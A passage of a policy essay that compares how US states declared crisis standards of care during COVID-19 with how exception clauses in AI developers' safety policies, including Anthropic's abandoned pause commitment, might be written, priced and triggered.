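This was rationing by any ordinary definition, and the ethics service had to work out how to do it from scratch. By its own conservative estimate, the service gave about 2,500 pieces of advice on groups of patients and hospital policy over six weeks. Mukherjee said that decisions at Bellevue about who got a modern ventilator and who got an old or borrowed one were often arbitrary. He also said that intensive care beds were empty 100 miles north of the city. In Massachusetts, a hospital's request for crisis standards would have prompted state officials to look for empty beds elsewhere.

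Elizabeth Chuang of Montefiore told the workshop that the state's silence also gave hospitals less reason to invest in triage procedures, because they did not know whether the state would recognise those procedures. Her team learned from interviews with planners around the country that hospitals in less supportive states worried about press coverage of leaked plans, so they skipped the exercises that would have exposed the plans' flaws. Montefiore's flaws included having to calculate hundreds of SOFA scores by hand and lacking a reliable count of the ventilators in use.

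Fins calls the state's failure to act an abdication. Powell and Chuang (2020), in *COVID in NYC*, also blame the state for not implementing its own guidance. Fins and Chuang had both spent years on triage plans, so they had reason to think a plan would have helped. It might have given doctors some legal protection and a common procedure. But the 2015 guidelines covered ventilators, and the hardest choices Fins recounts in detail were about dialysis. In October 2020, researchers from Johns Hopkins convened 15 directors of the city's intensive care units, and one theme of the discussion was that crisis plans had not matched clinical reality. Eric Toner presented the results that December at a webinar also titled *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*. His group wanted clear declarations in future, and wanted every plan to explain how to proceed if a declaration never came.

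### Arizona, June 2020

Arizona activated crisis standards on 26 June 2020, as New York's doctors had asked their own governor to do, but the Network for Public Health Law notes that the order let hospitals decide whether to use them. Apparently no Arizona hospital triaged ventilators, and *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* reports the same of New Mexico, which activated its plan in December 2020.

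An activation of this kind gives hospitals permission but does not commit them to any procedure. It may reassure a hospital that fears it will soon have to triage, but patients in two hospitals in the same town could face different rules. A Colorado health official told the National Academies' workshop that people found this hard to accept. They expected the state to hold hospitals to its standards, but a declaration let each hospital decide how to apply them.

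Some states activated crisis standards for narrower purposes. New Mexico declared them again in October 2021, partly so that health workers could take on tasks outside their usual roles. Colorado activated them for hospital staffing in November 2021 and for ambulance services in January 2022, and ended both on 17 February. It never activated its rules for rationing ventilators. These states may have benefited more from their declarations than Arizona did, since staff shortages were common and the orders dealt with them directly.

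### Alaska, October 2021

Alaska is the clearest case of hospitals rationing intensive care roughly as the planners had intended. Its COVID-19 cases rose by 72% in a few weeks during the Delta wave, the steepest increase in the country. It had 1.8 intensive care beds per 10,000 people, the third-lowest of any state, and moving a patient elsewhere could take several flights and sometimes days.

On 21 September the state set up a crisis care committee and directed hospitals to activate crisis standards, either on their own or with the state. On 2 October it activated them for 20 facilities, including some that were already using their own crisis procedures. Advisory Board's *'Choices we never wanted to make'* lists the state's reasons as short supplies, too few staff and difficulty transferring patients.

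A triage team at Providence Alaska Medical Center, the state's largest hospital, decided how to ration care in at least eight cases, according to the hospital's chief medical officer. In one, two critically ill COVID-19 patients needed the same specialised dialysis machine. The team chose between them, and the patient who had to wait later died. This account does not establish whether the machine would have saved that patient.

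The Wall Street Journal reported the eight cases on 3 October, one day after the state activated its crisis standards, so the team had probably made most of those decisions before the activation, under the hospital's own rules. The state's announcement gave official backing to rationing that was already under way, which may still have mattered to the doctors doing it.

Providence had few other places to send patients. New York's hospitals could in principle have sent theirs upstate, but smaller Alaskan hospitals normally sent their patients to Providence, which was already turning some of them away. The shortage therefore also harmed people in rural hospitals whose cases the triage team might never see.

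### Rationing without a declaration

*US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* (Butler, Wong and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 61 clinicians in 15 states in April and May 2020. None reported that their hospital had moved to crisis standards. Officially, then, these hospitals were providing at most contingency care, which should be functionally equivalent to normal care.

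One clinician said of care during COVID-19, "Everybody gets a little bit of bad care." Kidney specialists delayed dialysis until a patient was in immediate danger, or cut sessions to two hours. Some used a form of dialysis through the abdomen that they would normally have considered unsuitable for such sick patients, and a few of those patients had leaks or other complications. Doctors in one hospital kept people on ventilators designed for transport, which gave the doctors little information about possible lung damage.

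One clinician described a time when three patients needed dialysis and only one could get it. The chief medical officer toured the wards with the treating doctors and chose on his medical judgement, and the clinician thought the result was "pretty arbitrary". Other clinicians chose by age and existing illnesses. Many of them saw this as a normal part of practising medicine, partly because the word "rationing" was close to taboo. Some treated patients more aggressively than usual so that nobody could accuse them of withholding care.

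Whether crisis standards had been officially declared affected what help these doctors could get. When an intensive care team asked whether to offer dialysis to extraordinarily ill patients, one colleague reminded them that they were not under crisis standards, so the usual principles applied. A doctor at another hospital had enough beds and ventilators but too little dialysis, and wondered whether any triage plan existed if the rest of the system had not declared an emergency.

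A later study suggests that a declaration would not have solved these problems. Butler, Wightman and colleagues (2023), in *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*, interviewed 23 clinicians between December 2020 and December 2021. Of the 21 who completed a background survey, 15 said their state had declared a crisis. The clinicians reported that declarations changed little at the bedside, and some saw them mainly as a way to attract outside help or public attention. One doctor in Idaho, which had declared a crisis statewide, said the hospital never activated its triage committee and beds went to whoever came first or was "lucky enough to get that first phone call in".

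Planners had wanted to take these decisions away from the treating doctors, but the doctors ended up making them anyway, without knowing about the other patients waiting for the same bed. A Minnesota doctor with one place in a long-term care hospital gave it to a patient of about 50 rather than one of 80, deciding "in that moment" without much thought. The choice may well have been right, but nobody reviewed it, and the older patient had no way to appeal.

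Both studies have small samples, recruited partly through personal referrals. In the first, 37 of the 60 clinicians who gave their details worked on the Pacific coast, and most worked in large academic hospitals. The interviews establish that informal rationing happened in several states, both with and without a declaration, but they cannot establish how common it was.

The closest parallel in an AI policy is a provision in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy that allows temporary changes to safeguards. Staff under pressure may prefer small changes like these to a formal exception, and several together could reduce protection as much as the exception would.

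### Hospital strain and deaths

COVID-19 patients were more likely to die when hospitals were under strain. Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Association between caseload surge and COVID-19 survival in 558 U.S. hospitals*, studied 144,116 COVID-19 patients admitted between March and August 2020. For each month at each hospital, they measured strain as the number of patients, weighted by how ill they were, relative to the number of beds the hospital had before the pandemic. They then compared how often patients died in hospital or were discharged to end-of-life care in the more strained months and in the least strained half, adjusting for patients' risk.

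| Strain (percentile of hospital-months) | Increase in the odds of death |
|---|---|
| 50th to 75th | 11% |
| 75th to 90th | 24% |
| 90th to 95th | 42% |
| 95th to 99th | 59% |
| Above 99th | 100% |

Kadri and colleagues estimated that strain may have accounted for 5,868 deaths (plausible range 3,584 to 8,171), or 23.2% of those in the study. The link between strain and deaths was stronger in summer than in spring, even though doctors had better treatments by then. In its entry on the study, ASPR TRACIE treats this as a sign that many hospitals were in crisis conditions that people may not have recognised.

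Researchers applied a similar measure to 223,380 patients at 620 hospitals during the Delta wave, between July and November 2021, and attributed about 7,375 deaths, roughly one in five, to strain. ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave may have resulted from* (2024) reports that the pattern was the same in large hospitals with the most advanced equipment and in small ones with a single intensive care unit.

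In *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a government modeling study, French, Hulse and colleagues (2021) estimated that if intensive care units nationwide were 75% full, about 12,000 additional deaths from all causes would follow two weeks later. Above 100%, the estimate rose to 80,000 (range about 54,000 to 133,000). They caution that full units do not directly cause all these deaths, since high occupancy also indicates wider problems, such as closed services and people staying away from hospital.

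Evidence on how patients without COVID-19 fared is mixed. *Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality* found that among US surgical patients in spring 2020, the odds of death after surgery rose 38% more in hospitals with very high numbers of COVID-19 patients than in hospitals with few. The increase was concentrated in urgent and emergency operations. A Canadian study, *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*, notes that 18 of 30 pre-pandemic observational studies found more deaths among inpatients when hospitals were strained. It describes pandemic research on patients with other conditions as mixed and mostly limited to particular illnesses, intensive care or the first wave.

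All these studies are observational, and Kadri and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between patients could explain part of their result. But they found that the odds of death rose steadily with strain and were already higher at moderate levels, where few people would think of declaring an emergency. This is a problem for any plan that depends on a sharp line between contingency and crisis.

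The figures also measure the effect of strain, not of activating a plan. No study seems to have compared similar hospitals with and without an activation, so nobody knows whether declaring crisis standards saved lives. The comparison would be difficult because states tended to declare when conditions were bad, so hospitals under a declaration could have had more deaths even if it helped them. Researchers would also have little difference to measure if hospitals seldom changed how they allocated care after a declaration.

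### Why states and hospitals rarely used their plans

The most favourable explanation is that hospitals found enough extra capacity. This accounts well for why New York did not triage ventilators. New Mexico also spread patients across the state through a single call centre, and some of its hospitals expanded to 150% of their licensed capacity. But the dialysis shortages and mortality studies show that care fell below its normal standard even with the new beds. Finding enough ventilators also cannot explain why so many states with crisis conditions made no declaration.

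The plans also suited COVID-19 poorly. Of the 31 state documents that Romney and colleagues reviewed, 18 dealt specifically with pandemic influenza. New York's guidelines called for doctors to reassess patients every two or three days, but someone with COVID-19 might need a month on a ventilator. State health officials discussed longer intervals in March 2020, but they never issued revised guidelines or explained why not. Fins considers doubts about SOFA the most objective reason they didn't act. Officials also faced objections that the scoring could discriminate against disabled people.

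Hospitals also moved in and out of crisis from week to week, and one resource could run out while others were plentiful. A state that waited for a clear and lasting emergency could wait through several short ones. ASPR TRACIE reports that this made it hard to decide when to declare crisis standards, and *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* reports the same. This explanation is convincing for borderline cases, but less so for states where hospitals were short of oxygen or ventilators and doctors had to make painful choices.

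Fear of lawsuits probably deterred formal triage more than it deterred declarations. Most states gave doctors no extra legal protection, and ASPR TRACIE argues that this practically ruled out any structured system. A doctor who quietly shortens everyone's dialysis leaves less evidence than a committee that records which patient it refused. But New York did not activate its plan even after passing an immunity law, which doctors found ambiguous.

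Many observers also blame politics. Fins suggests that it was easier for New York's leaders to add beds than to admit that resources were limited. The bioethicist Martin Strosberg writes that "the politicians punted", leaving hospitals unsure where they stood legally. The National Academies' *Evolving Crisis Standards of Care and Ongoing Lessons from COVID-19* (2022) quotes a speaker who described leaders as reluctant even to acknowledge crisis conditions. The political explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal and comes from people who wanted the plans used. Fins calls his account of the state's motives speculation.

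If the political explanation is right, it applies only partly to AI. A governor who declares crisis standards publicly admits that hospitals can no longer cope, and gains little from doing so. An AI developer, unlike a governor, has a commercial motive to relax its safeguards. But if its policy requires a public announcement, it has the same reason as a governor to avoid making one. It may then be tempted to lower a safeguard without invoking the relaxation clause, by calling the change temporary or reinterpreting the requirement.

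## Deciding whether to write an exception in advance

Officials seldom invoked the hospital plans during COVID-19, and doctors rationed care without them. That experience weakens the case for writing an exception in advance, but the alternatives also have problems. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), written soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the law professor Oren Gross compares the options open to a constitutional government in a violent emergency, such as a war or a terrorist campaign. The government can keep its ordinary rules whatever happens, or write emergency powers into the law. Gross proposes another option, in which officials break the law openly and leave the public to judge them afterwards. The drafter of a frontier safety policy faces much the same choice.

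### A rule with no exception

Defenders of rules without exceptions know that people will sometimes break them, but they are more concerned about the many less serious cases. Gross takes this argument from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who called it a strategy of resistance. Judges may give way to the government in wartime whatever the law says, but if lawmakers tell them in advance that this is allowed, they will probably also give way under milder pressure. Likewise, an AI company's board might break a safety commitment in order to stop an attack on the power grid, yet keep it when a rival launches a product, provided nobody has told the board that the commitment allows exceptions.

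Writing an exception in advance also makes it more likely to be used, because officials are more likely to use a power they already have than one they must first create. An unscrupulous leader may stir up fear to justify invoking it. Without an exception, anyone who breaks the rule risks public exposure and lawsuits, and has to persuade people that the breach was necessary.

The US Supreme Court took this position in *Ex parte Milligan* in 1866. It freed an Indiana civilian convicted by a military commission, and Justice Davis wrote that the Constitution applied "equally in war and in peace". Admirers called the opinion courageous, but sceptics thought judges would ignore it in a real war. The Court itself did not rule until about a year after the Civil War ended.

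The main objection is that a rule like this encourages hypocrisy. Interrogators in Israel's General Security Service thought legal limits would stop them from preventing terrorist attacks, so they used force illegally. In 1987, the Landau Commission concluded that a state that professes the rule of law while tolerating such a practice is choosing to ignore violations of the law. Gross adds that once people see officials routinely ignoring one rule, they may lose respect for the others. In 2020, some doctors cut dialysis short in hospitals that had never declared a crisis, so their practice similarly differed from the official standard.

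A rule with no exceptions works best when nobody can describe an emergency that breaking it would relieve. For example, it is hard to think of a disaster that an AI company could ease by letting the general public get help making a pathogen.

### An exception written in advance

People who write an exception in calm conditions can settle its terms before they know who will benefit. They can require whoever uses it to keep records, notify others and stop by a certain date. Anyone who later suspects abuse can check what happened against the written terms.

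An exception may also persuade people to make a promise they would otherwise refuse. METR included one in its original 2023 proposal for frontier safety policies because it feared that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the proposal and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, quotes the exception in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). It would let a developer keep building stronger models if it believed that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, such as lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

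Gross has two objections to exceptions of this kind. The first is that such exceptions are easy to manipulate, because the people who want to use them usually also interpret them, and judges rarely block a government's actions during a crisis. The second is that they tend to outlast the emergency. Courts cite emergency rulings as precedents in ordinary cases, governments keep the agencies they created, and the public gets used to the new powers. The second objection applies strongly to AI policies, since the competitor clauses developers have written so far contain no expiry date.

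### Breaking the rule openly

Gross prefers what he calls the extra-legal measures model, in which the rule stays absolute. An official who faces a grave danger may break it for the public good, but must then fully disclose what happened and accept the consequences. The public decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to punish the official or approve the breach. Legislators can pass a law protecting the official from lawsuits, a jury can refuse to convict, or voters can re-elect the official.

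Gross's examples include a naval captain, George Little, who seized a ship on the president's instructions during an undeclared war with France. The instructions went further than Congress had authorised, and in 1804 the Supreme Court held Little personally liable for damages. Congress repaid him from the Treasury in 1807, but he could not have known that it would.

That uncertainty is deliberate. Gross argues that it makes breaking the law riskier for officials, so they will do it only when they think the need is great. This option also covers emergencies that no drafter foresaw, and it leaves no standing power for a later official to misuse.

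Gross considers the objection that a government that breaks its own laws teaches citizens to break them too. The deterrent can also weaken. When Americans sue federal officials for violating their constitutional rights, the government now pays the damages almost automatically, so the officials risk much less than Little did.

For an AI company, the biggest difficulty is finding someone to judge the breach. Voters cannot remove its directors, and its shareholders may profit from the breach. Regulators could do some of the judging, because California now requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. But the people exposed to the added risk have no established way to approve or reject what the company did. A company that wants to rely on breaking its rules openly would have to name a judge beforehand, which means writing part of an exception in advance.

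### What an exception should cost to use

One economic model of the choice between firm and flexible promises concerns central banks. A government that wants low inflation can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but this banker will do too little to support output when a severe shock hits the economy. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, although using it would also harm the government. That harm is worth accepting in an extreme shock but not in ordinary disagreements. The banker knows this and, when an extreme shock comes, changes policy in time to keep the job.

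In this model, the government's power can have an effect even if the government never uses it. So although there is no record of AI developers using their clauses, the clauses may still have had an influence.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) analyses a similar problem in trade agreements. Governments promise each other low trade barriers without knowing which industries will later demand protection. An escape clause lets a government raise a barrier temporarily when political pressure is unexpectedly strong, provided it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. In practice, it might compensate its trading partners by lowering tariffs on other goods.

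Rosendorff and Milner conclude that agreements with an escape clause are easier to reach and last longer, provided the negotiators set the right penalty for using it. If the penalty is too light, governments will use the clause all the time and the promise will mean little. If it is too heavy, a government under severe pressure may abandon the agreement altogether.

An invented example shows how the burden of invoking a relaxation clause affects its use. Suppose an AI developer promises to maintain a safeguard, and consider the next 100 quarters. In 2 of them there is a real emergency, and keeping the safeguard would cause 50 units of harm each time. In another 40, the company is tempted to drop the safeguard for commercial reasons and would gain 3 units each time. Nothing happens in the other 58. Assume for now that the company cares about all the harm in an emergency, and that it uses the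 clause whenever the benefit exceeds the burden of invoking it.

| Cost of invoking the clause | Emergencies in which the company uses it | Temptations in which the company uses it | Harm from keeping the rule in emergencies | Total cost of invocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 40 | 100 | 0 |

If the company loses nothing by using the clause, it gains 120 units from its 40 temptations, and the public goes without the safeguard in 42 of 100 quarters. If it loses 5 units with each use, it resists every temptation and gives up 10 units in total to avoid 100 units of harm. If it loses 60 units with each use, it never uses the clause, so the result is the same as with no exception. Any loss between 3 and 50 units per use would lead the company to use the clause in emergencies but not when tempted.

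An exception that a developer can invoke without penalty can be worse for the public than no exception. Suppose keeping the rule through two emergencies would do 100 units of harm, and the exception would lead the developer to relax the rule forty times unnecessarily. If each unnecessary relaxation does more than 2.5 units of harm to other people, the public would be better off with an absolute rule.

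The penalty can be a fine, a public admission, an outside review, or a delay to the company's next release. Karnofsky describes a mild deterrent that he thinks already works. In 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining how its ASL-3 protections met its own standard. Since then, when employees have considered changing the filters or exempting a customer from them, someone has often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky says this discourages changes that add risk without ruling them out. This is one insider's impression, and it concerns small decisions, like the 3-unit temptations in the example.

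### When a temptation is worth more than the cost

Suppose one of the 40 temptations is a chance, worth 30 units, to release a model before a rival does. If the company loses only 5 units by using the clause, it will use it. The drafter can prevent this by raising the loss to 40 units, which still leaves the clause available in a real emergency.

If the early release is worth 80 units, however, the drafter can't solve the problem. The company would hold back only if using the clause lost it more than 80 units, and then it wouldn't use the clause in a 50-unit emergency either. The commercial stakes for frontier AI companies may well be this large. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have required a slowdown that Karnofsky thought might last for years.

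The example also depends on the company caring about all 50 units of harm in an emergency. If most of the harm falls on the public, the company may act as though only 2 units were at stake. An emergency will then matter less to it than an ordinary temptation, and no price will deter it from relaxing the commitment under ordinary temptation without also deterring it in an emergency. This problem is less serious in trade, because a government that raises a tariff usually feels the political pressure itself.

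Open rule-breaking has an advantage here, because the people judging a breach can consider the company's reasons. Suppose they impose a penalty of 60 units whenever they reject the company's excuse. If they accept the excuse 80% of the time in a real emergency, the expected penalty is 12 units (20% of 60). If they accept it only 10% of the time for a commercial breach, the expected penalty is 54 units. The company will therefore act in a 50-unit emergency and pass up the 30-unit early release, but it will still go ahead with the 80-unit release.

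These figures are also invented, and they assume that judges can tell an emergency from an excuse and make the company pay. A written exception can achieve a similar result if it requires someone outside the company to confirm the emergency first. If that person can refuse, they can block misuse even when the temptation is worth 80 units. The price then only has to discourage minor abuse, such as repeated weak requests.

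### Whether people relied on Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and the argument that followed is the best available test of these ideas in AI. The company had always kept the right to revise its policy and had written narrow exceptions into it. But many people believed the pause was binding, largely because Anthropic's employees told them so.

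The fullest account is thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When a critic complained online that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

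After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Another employee, Drake Thomas, thought critics were reading too much into that exchange but accepted their broader complaint. He said that Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than was justified, and that this showed poor judgement. His admission is strong evidence because he supports the new policy.

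It is harder to establish what people did because of these assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, accused Anthropic of using the commitments to dismiss critics and recruit people who cared about safety. He also said the company had used them to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have accepted tougher regulation.

Thomas expected that some critics' concerns had been dismissed, and agreed that the policy had played a role in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation because he thought the aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them. Nobody can know what governments would have done otherwise, but his admission about recruitment means some people probably chose their jobs partly because of the promise.

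In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published with the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) say they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause and point out that the exception had always made the promise conditional. They still fault the company for not correcting the common impression that the pause was binding. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. An exception in a footnote protects the company but does little for people who rely on the promise without knowing about the exception.

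### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's public explanation was competition. Semafor quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". He also said it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the old policy. People generally understood it to require protection against theft by states once models reached the next level of capability, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach that level within two years. He saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be similar. The goal was also too remote to motivate people. Staff could attempt long shots that would probably waste resources, or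 make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because finding them could have stopped the company's work. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. But he helped to run the policy, and few insiders admit to such pressure. If keeping a promise would do a company too much harm and an exception is hard to invoke, the company can still avoid the promise by concluding that it doesn't yet apply.

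The old policy had worked better where its target was achievable. Karnofsky believes that without a very similar policy, Anthropic would not have made its filters for weapons-related requests so hard to bypass, because the work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. This supports retaining firm commitments that a company can fulfil.

Critics fear that Anthropic will invest less in difficult safeguards now that missing a target no longer means stopping. Karnofsky replies that public embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews still give staff a strong incentive, though he concedes it is weaker than the threat of a halt. Nobody yet has the evidence to settle this disagreement, and Karnofsky spent a year promoting the change he is defending.

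### Whether a written exception would have helped

Anthropic already had an exception when it dropped the promise, and the reason it went unused helps answer whether to write one in advance. The exception, a 2025 footnote about competitors, was written for a careful company overtaken by a reckless one. It did not cover a leading company that could not meet its own standard, and thezvi points out that Anthropic is now prepared to cross a threshold before anyone else does.

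To use the clause, a developer would also have had to announce, in METR's suggested wording, that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. Karnofsky thinks a company may spend a long time in what he calls a grey zone, unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high. A company in that position cannot honestly make such an announcement. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

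Karnofsky also doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone. He expects other developers would have learned that a company can scrap its commitments once they become inconvenient. If he is right, invoking the clause would have had almost no consequences for Anthropic, like the clause in the example that carries no penalty. That is a good reason to attach heavier consequences to invoking the clause, but a weaker reason to give up the promise.

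Williams and Freund object that a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that it was adding very little risk, even when it was adding a lot. They conclude that Anthropic did better to drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. But the temptation remains under the new policy, because Anthropic can still defend going ahead partly by arguing that its own marginal risk is low. That argument now gets better scrutiny, because the company must publish it and sometimes put it to its board and the Trust.

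A better exception would have solved part of the problem. If Anthropic had stated on the first page of its 2023 policy that the pause depended on what its rivals did, fewer people would have misunderstood it. The company would probably also have won less goodwill from critics and recruits, which gives any developer a reason to make its exceptions hard to notice. But no wording could have made the security target achievable in two years. Anthropic needed either a more realistic target or an exception for a leading developer that had tried hard and failed to meet the target.

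In some respects Anthropic did what Gross recommends. It announced and defended the change before releasing a model that the old rule would have forbidden. Habryka thinks the company was right to abandon an unworkable policy and that people should still hold it to account for breaking a promise. But nobody outside the company could approve or reject the change, so the main penalty was a loss of trust.

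A drafter can combine different options in one policy. A promise should have no exception if the company can keep it and no plausible emergency would justify breaking it. A written exception makes sense where the drafter can describe the emergency and make the clause burdensome to use. For emergencies that nobody foresaw, the policy can require the company to disclose any breach immediately and submit to a judge named in advance.

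### Where the hospital comparison fails

Hospital plans are a useful model for the written exception, but a hospital does not cause the surge of patients that fills its beds, and activating its plan cannot bring on the next one. AI developers, by contrast, help create the race they may later cite as a reason for lowering their safeguards. Each stronger model puts pressure on rivals to catch up, and Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity.

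In the invented example, there were 2 emergencies in 100 quarters whatever the company did. If the company's own releases provoke its rivals and raise the number to 20, a clause that looks sensible in each case may still leave the public worse off overall. A drafter therefore has to ask how the company contributed to the situation, which hospital planners did not have to do.

The facts of a hospital shortage are also easier to agree on. Staff can count the available ventilators and the patients who need them, and they can see which patients are getting worse. Doctors still disagreed about where contingency care ended and crisis care began, and some shortages, such as the one in dialysis, surprised them. An AI developer, however, has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, often from tests whose meaning experts dispute. It may also know very little about its rivals'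 unreleased models. Even a large trial left Anthropic unsure how dangerous its own model was, so a drafter cannot expect a trigger for AI to be as clear as one for a hospital shortage.

The two cases differ most in who bears the harm. When a triage team gives the last intensive care bed to one patient, it knows who will go without. It can explain the decision to that patient's family, provide other treatment and, under a plan like the one in Massachusetts, hear an appeal. Hospitals can also consult the public beforehand about how to choose between patients, although the scores they chose remain disputed. If an AI company weakens a safeguard and someone uses its model to start an epidemic, the victims could be anywhere in the world and may never have used the company's products. They would have had no chance to object, and the company could not have identified them in advance to ask.

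## Defining the emergency and choosing who declares it

A developer that writes an exception into its policy has to define the emergency and name the person who may declare it. The choice of person matters because most emergencies take judgement to recognise, not just a measurement, and even a careful definition does little good if the wrong person applies it. US hospital planners worked on both problems for years before COVID-19, and Idaho's records from 2021 show how one state handled a declaration from the first request to the end.

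### Indicators and triggers

The Institute of Medicine's 2013 toolkit separates indicators, which warn of trouble, from triggers, which call for a decision. The waiting time in an emergency department, for example, is an indicator. If it rises from two hours to four, managers should watch it more closely, but they don't have to act yet. The hospital might set its trigger at six hours, and once waits pass that point, managers call in more staff and send less urgent patients to clinics.

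Even a simple count can mislead. Suppose a region sets a trigger at fewer than 15 free intensive care beds, and its hospitals have 20 empty beds but only enough nurses for 12. The region meets the trigger only if it excludes beds it can't staff. The Institute of Medicine wanted planners to settle such definitions in advance. It also pointed out that a state can have plenty of free beds in total while particular hospitals are far beyond their normal capacity.

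The toolkit recommends beginning with the actions a hospital might have to take, then looking for information that would show when to take them. Planners who begin with the data tend to end up with a long list of measurements and no idea how to act on them. An AI developer would similarly begin with a particular safeguard, ask what could justify lowering it, and only then choose what to measure.

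### Automatic triggers and triggers that call a meeting

Some triggers are automatic, which the Institute of Medicine calls "scripted". If an accident has more than 20 victims, for instance, frontline staff activate the hospital's mass casualty plan without asking anyone. This saves time, but it may commit too many people to a minor incident or too few to a serious one.

Other triggers only start a discussion. In 2011 a storm system produced tornadoes in Joplin, Missouri, and in Minneapolis. The first devastated Joplin, and health services there immediately activated their disaster plans. The second passed through a Minneapolis neighbourhood, where early reports described mostly minor injuries and no hospital activated its plan. A rule that activated the plan whenever a tornado touched down would have worked in Joplin but would have activated it unnecessarily in Minneapolis.

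When a trigger calls for discussion, planners have to specify who receives the warning, who analyses it and who decides. Otherwise everyone can wait for someone else to act, as New York's hospitals and state government did in 2020. A procedure is also hard to invent on the spot, because people under stress consider fewer options and repeat earlier decisions, even ones that worked badly, according to research the toolkit cites.

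Forecasts make the choice harder, because acting on a false alarm can kill people too. In 2005, 23 nursing home patients died in a bus fire while leaving the Houston area ahead of Hurricane Rita, which largely spared the city. False alarms also make the next warning less convincing. New York ordered evacuations for Hurricane Irene in 2011, but the expected storm surge never came. The Institute of Medicine suggests this may have made hospital leaders overconfident a year later, when Hurricane Sandy knocked out infrastructure at two lower Manhattan hospitals and forced hurried evacuations.

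A policy can combine the two kinds of trigger well by making the meeting automatic and leaving the decision to the people who attend. If a number alone could lower an AI safeguard, anyone able to influence the number could lower it. With the combined trigger, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary meeting. Requiring the people at the meeting to record a yes or a no, with reasons, also prevents them from leaving the question undecided, as officials did in many states during the pandemic.

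### How Idaho declared a crisis

Idaho wrote a crisis plan in 2020, but activating it meant going through the governor and a series of committees. On 11 December, as hospitals filled up, the state's Board of Health and Welfare held an emergency meeting and approved a faster procedure that let the director of the state health department, Dave Jeppesen, decide with advice from a committee. According to East Idaho News' *Idaho health leaders OK crisis health care rationing rule*, board member Wendy Jaquet worried that this was "a huge amount of power for the director". Jeppesen answered that the state needed a quick route in case a disaster made it hard to reach the committee.

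The text of the rule is in the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Crisis Standards of Care for Healthcare Entities* (2021). The procedure has five steps:

1. A hospital or other health provider asks the state to activate crisis standards.
2. The department's senior leaders check whether the provider and the state have tried every other option and critical shortages remain. If so, the director convenes the committee.
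3. The provider describes the shortage and what it has done about it. State officials describe the state and federal help they have tried or could still try.
4. The committee recommends activation if it finds that no options remain and that the shortage is serious enough to justify a lower standard of care.
5. The director decides. If he declares a crisis, officials immediately tell hospitals, the media and the public.

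The rule sets no numerical threshold for a shortage. It defines one as any limit on space, staff or supplies that impairs a provider's ability to give the usual standard of care, so the committee and the director have to judge whether one exists.

The first request came from Kootenai Health, a hospital in Coeur d'Alene, during the Delta wave. The committee met online on 6 September 2021 and found that hospitals in northern Idaho had exhausted every contingency measure for their staff shortages. Jeppesen activated crisis standards in two health districts the same day. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's announcement, *Idaho activates Crisis Standards of Care in North Idaho*, lists ten affected hospitals and leaves each to apply the standards as needed under its own policies.

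St. Luke's Health System then made its own request. The committee met again on 15 September, and the next day the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare extended the activation to the whole state. Conditions then worsened. The radio station KISU (2021) reported that more than 750 people with COVID-19 were in Idaho's hospitals each day from 20 to 27 September.

The state had to check the shortages daily while the standards were in force (Baker-White and Davis, 2021, *Scarce Medical Resources Caused by COVID-19 Lead to Difficult Allocation Decisions*). Jeppesen ended the statewide activation on 22 November, after 67 days, but kept the far north under crisis standards until 20 December. In mid-November, COVID-19 patients still made up about as large a share of intensive care patients as at the peak of the previous winter's surge. Idaho had not activated its plan that winter, so ending the statewide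 activation was at least consistent with that earlier decision.

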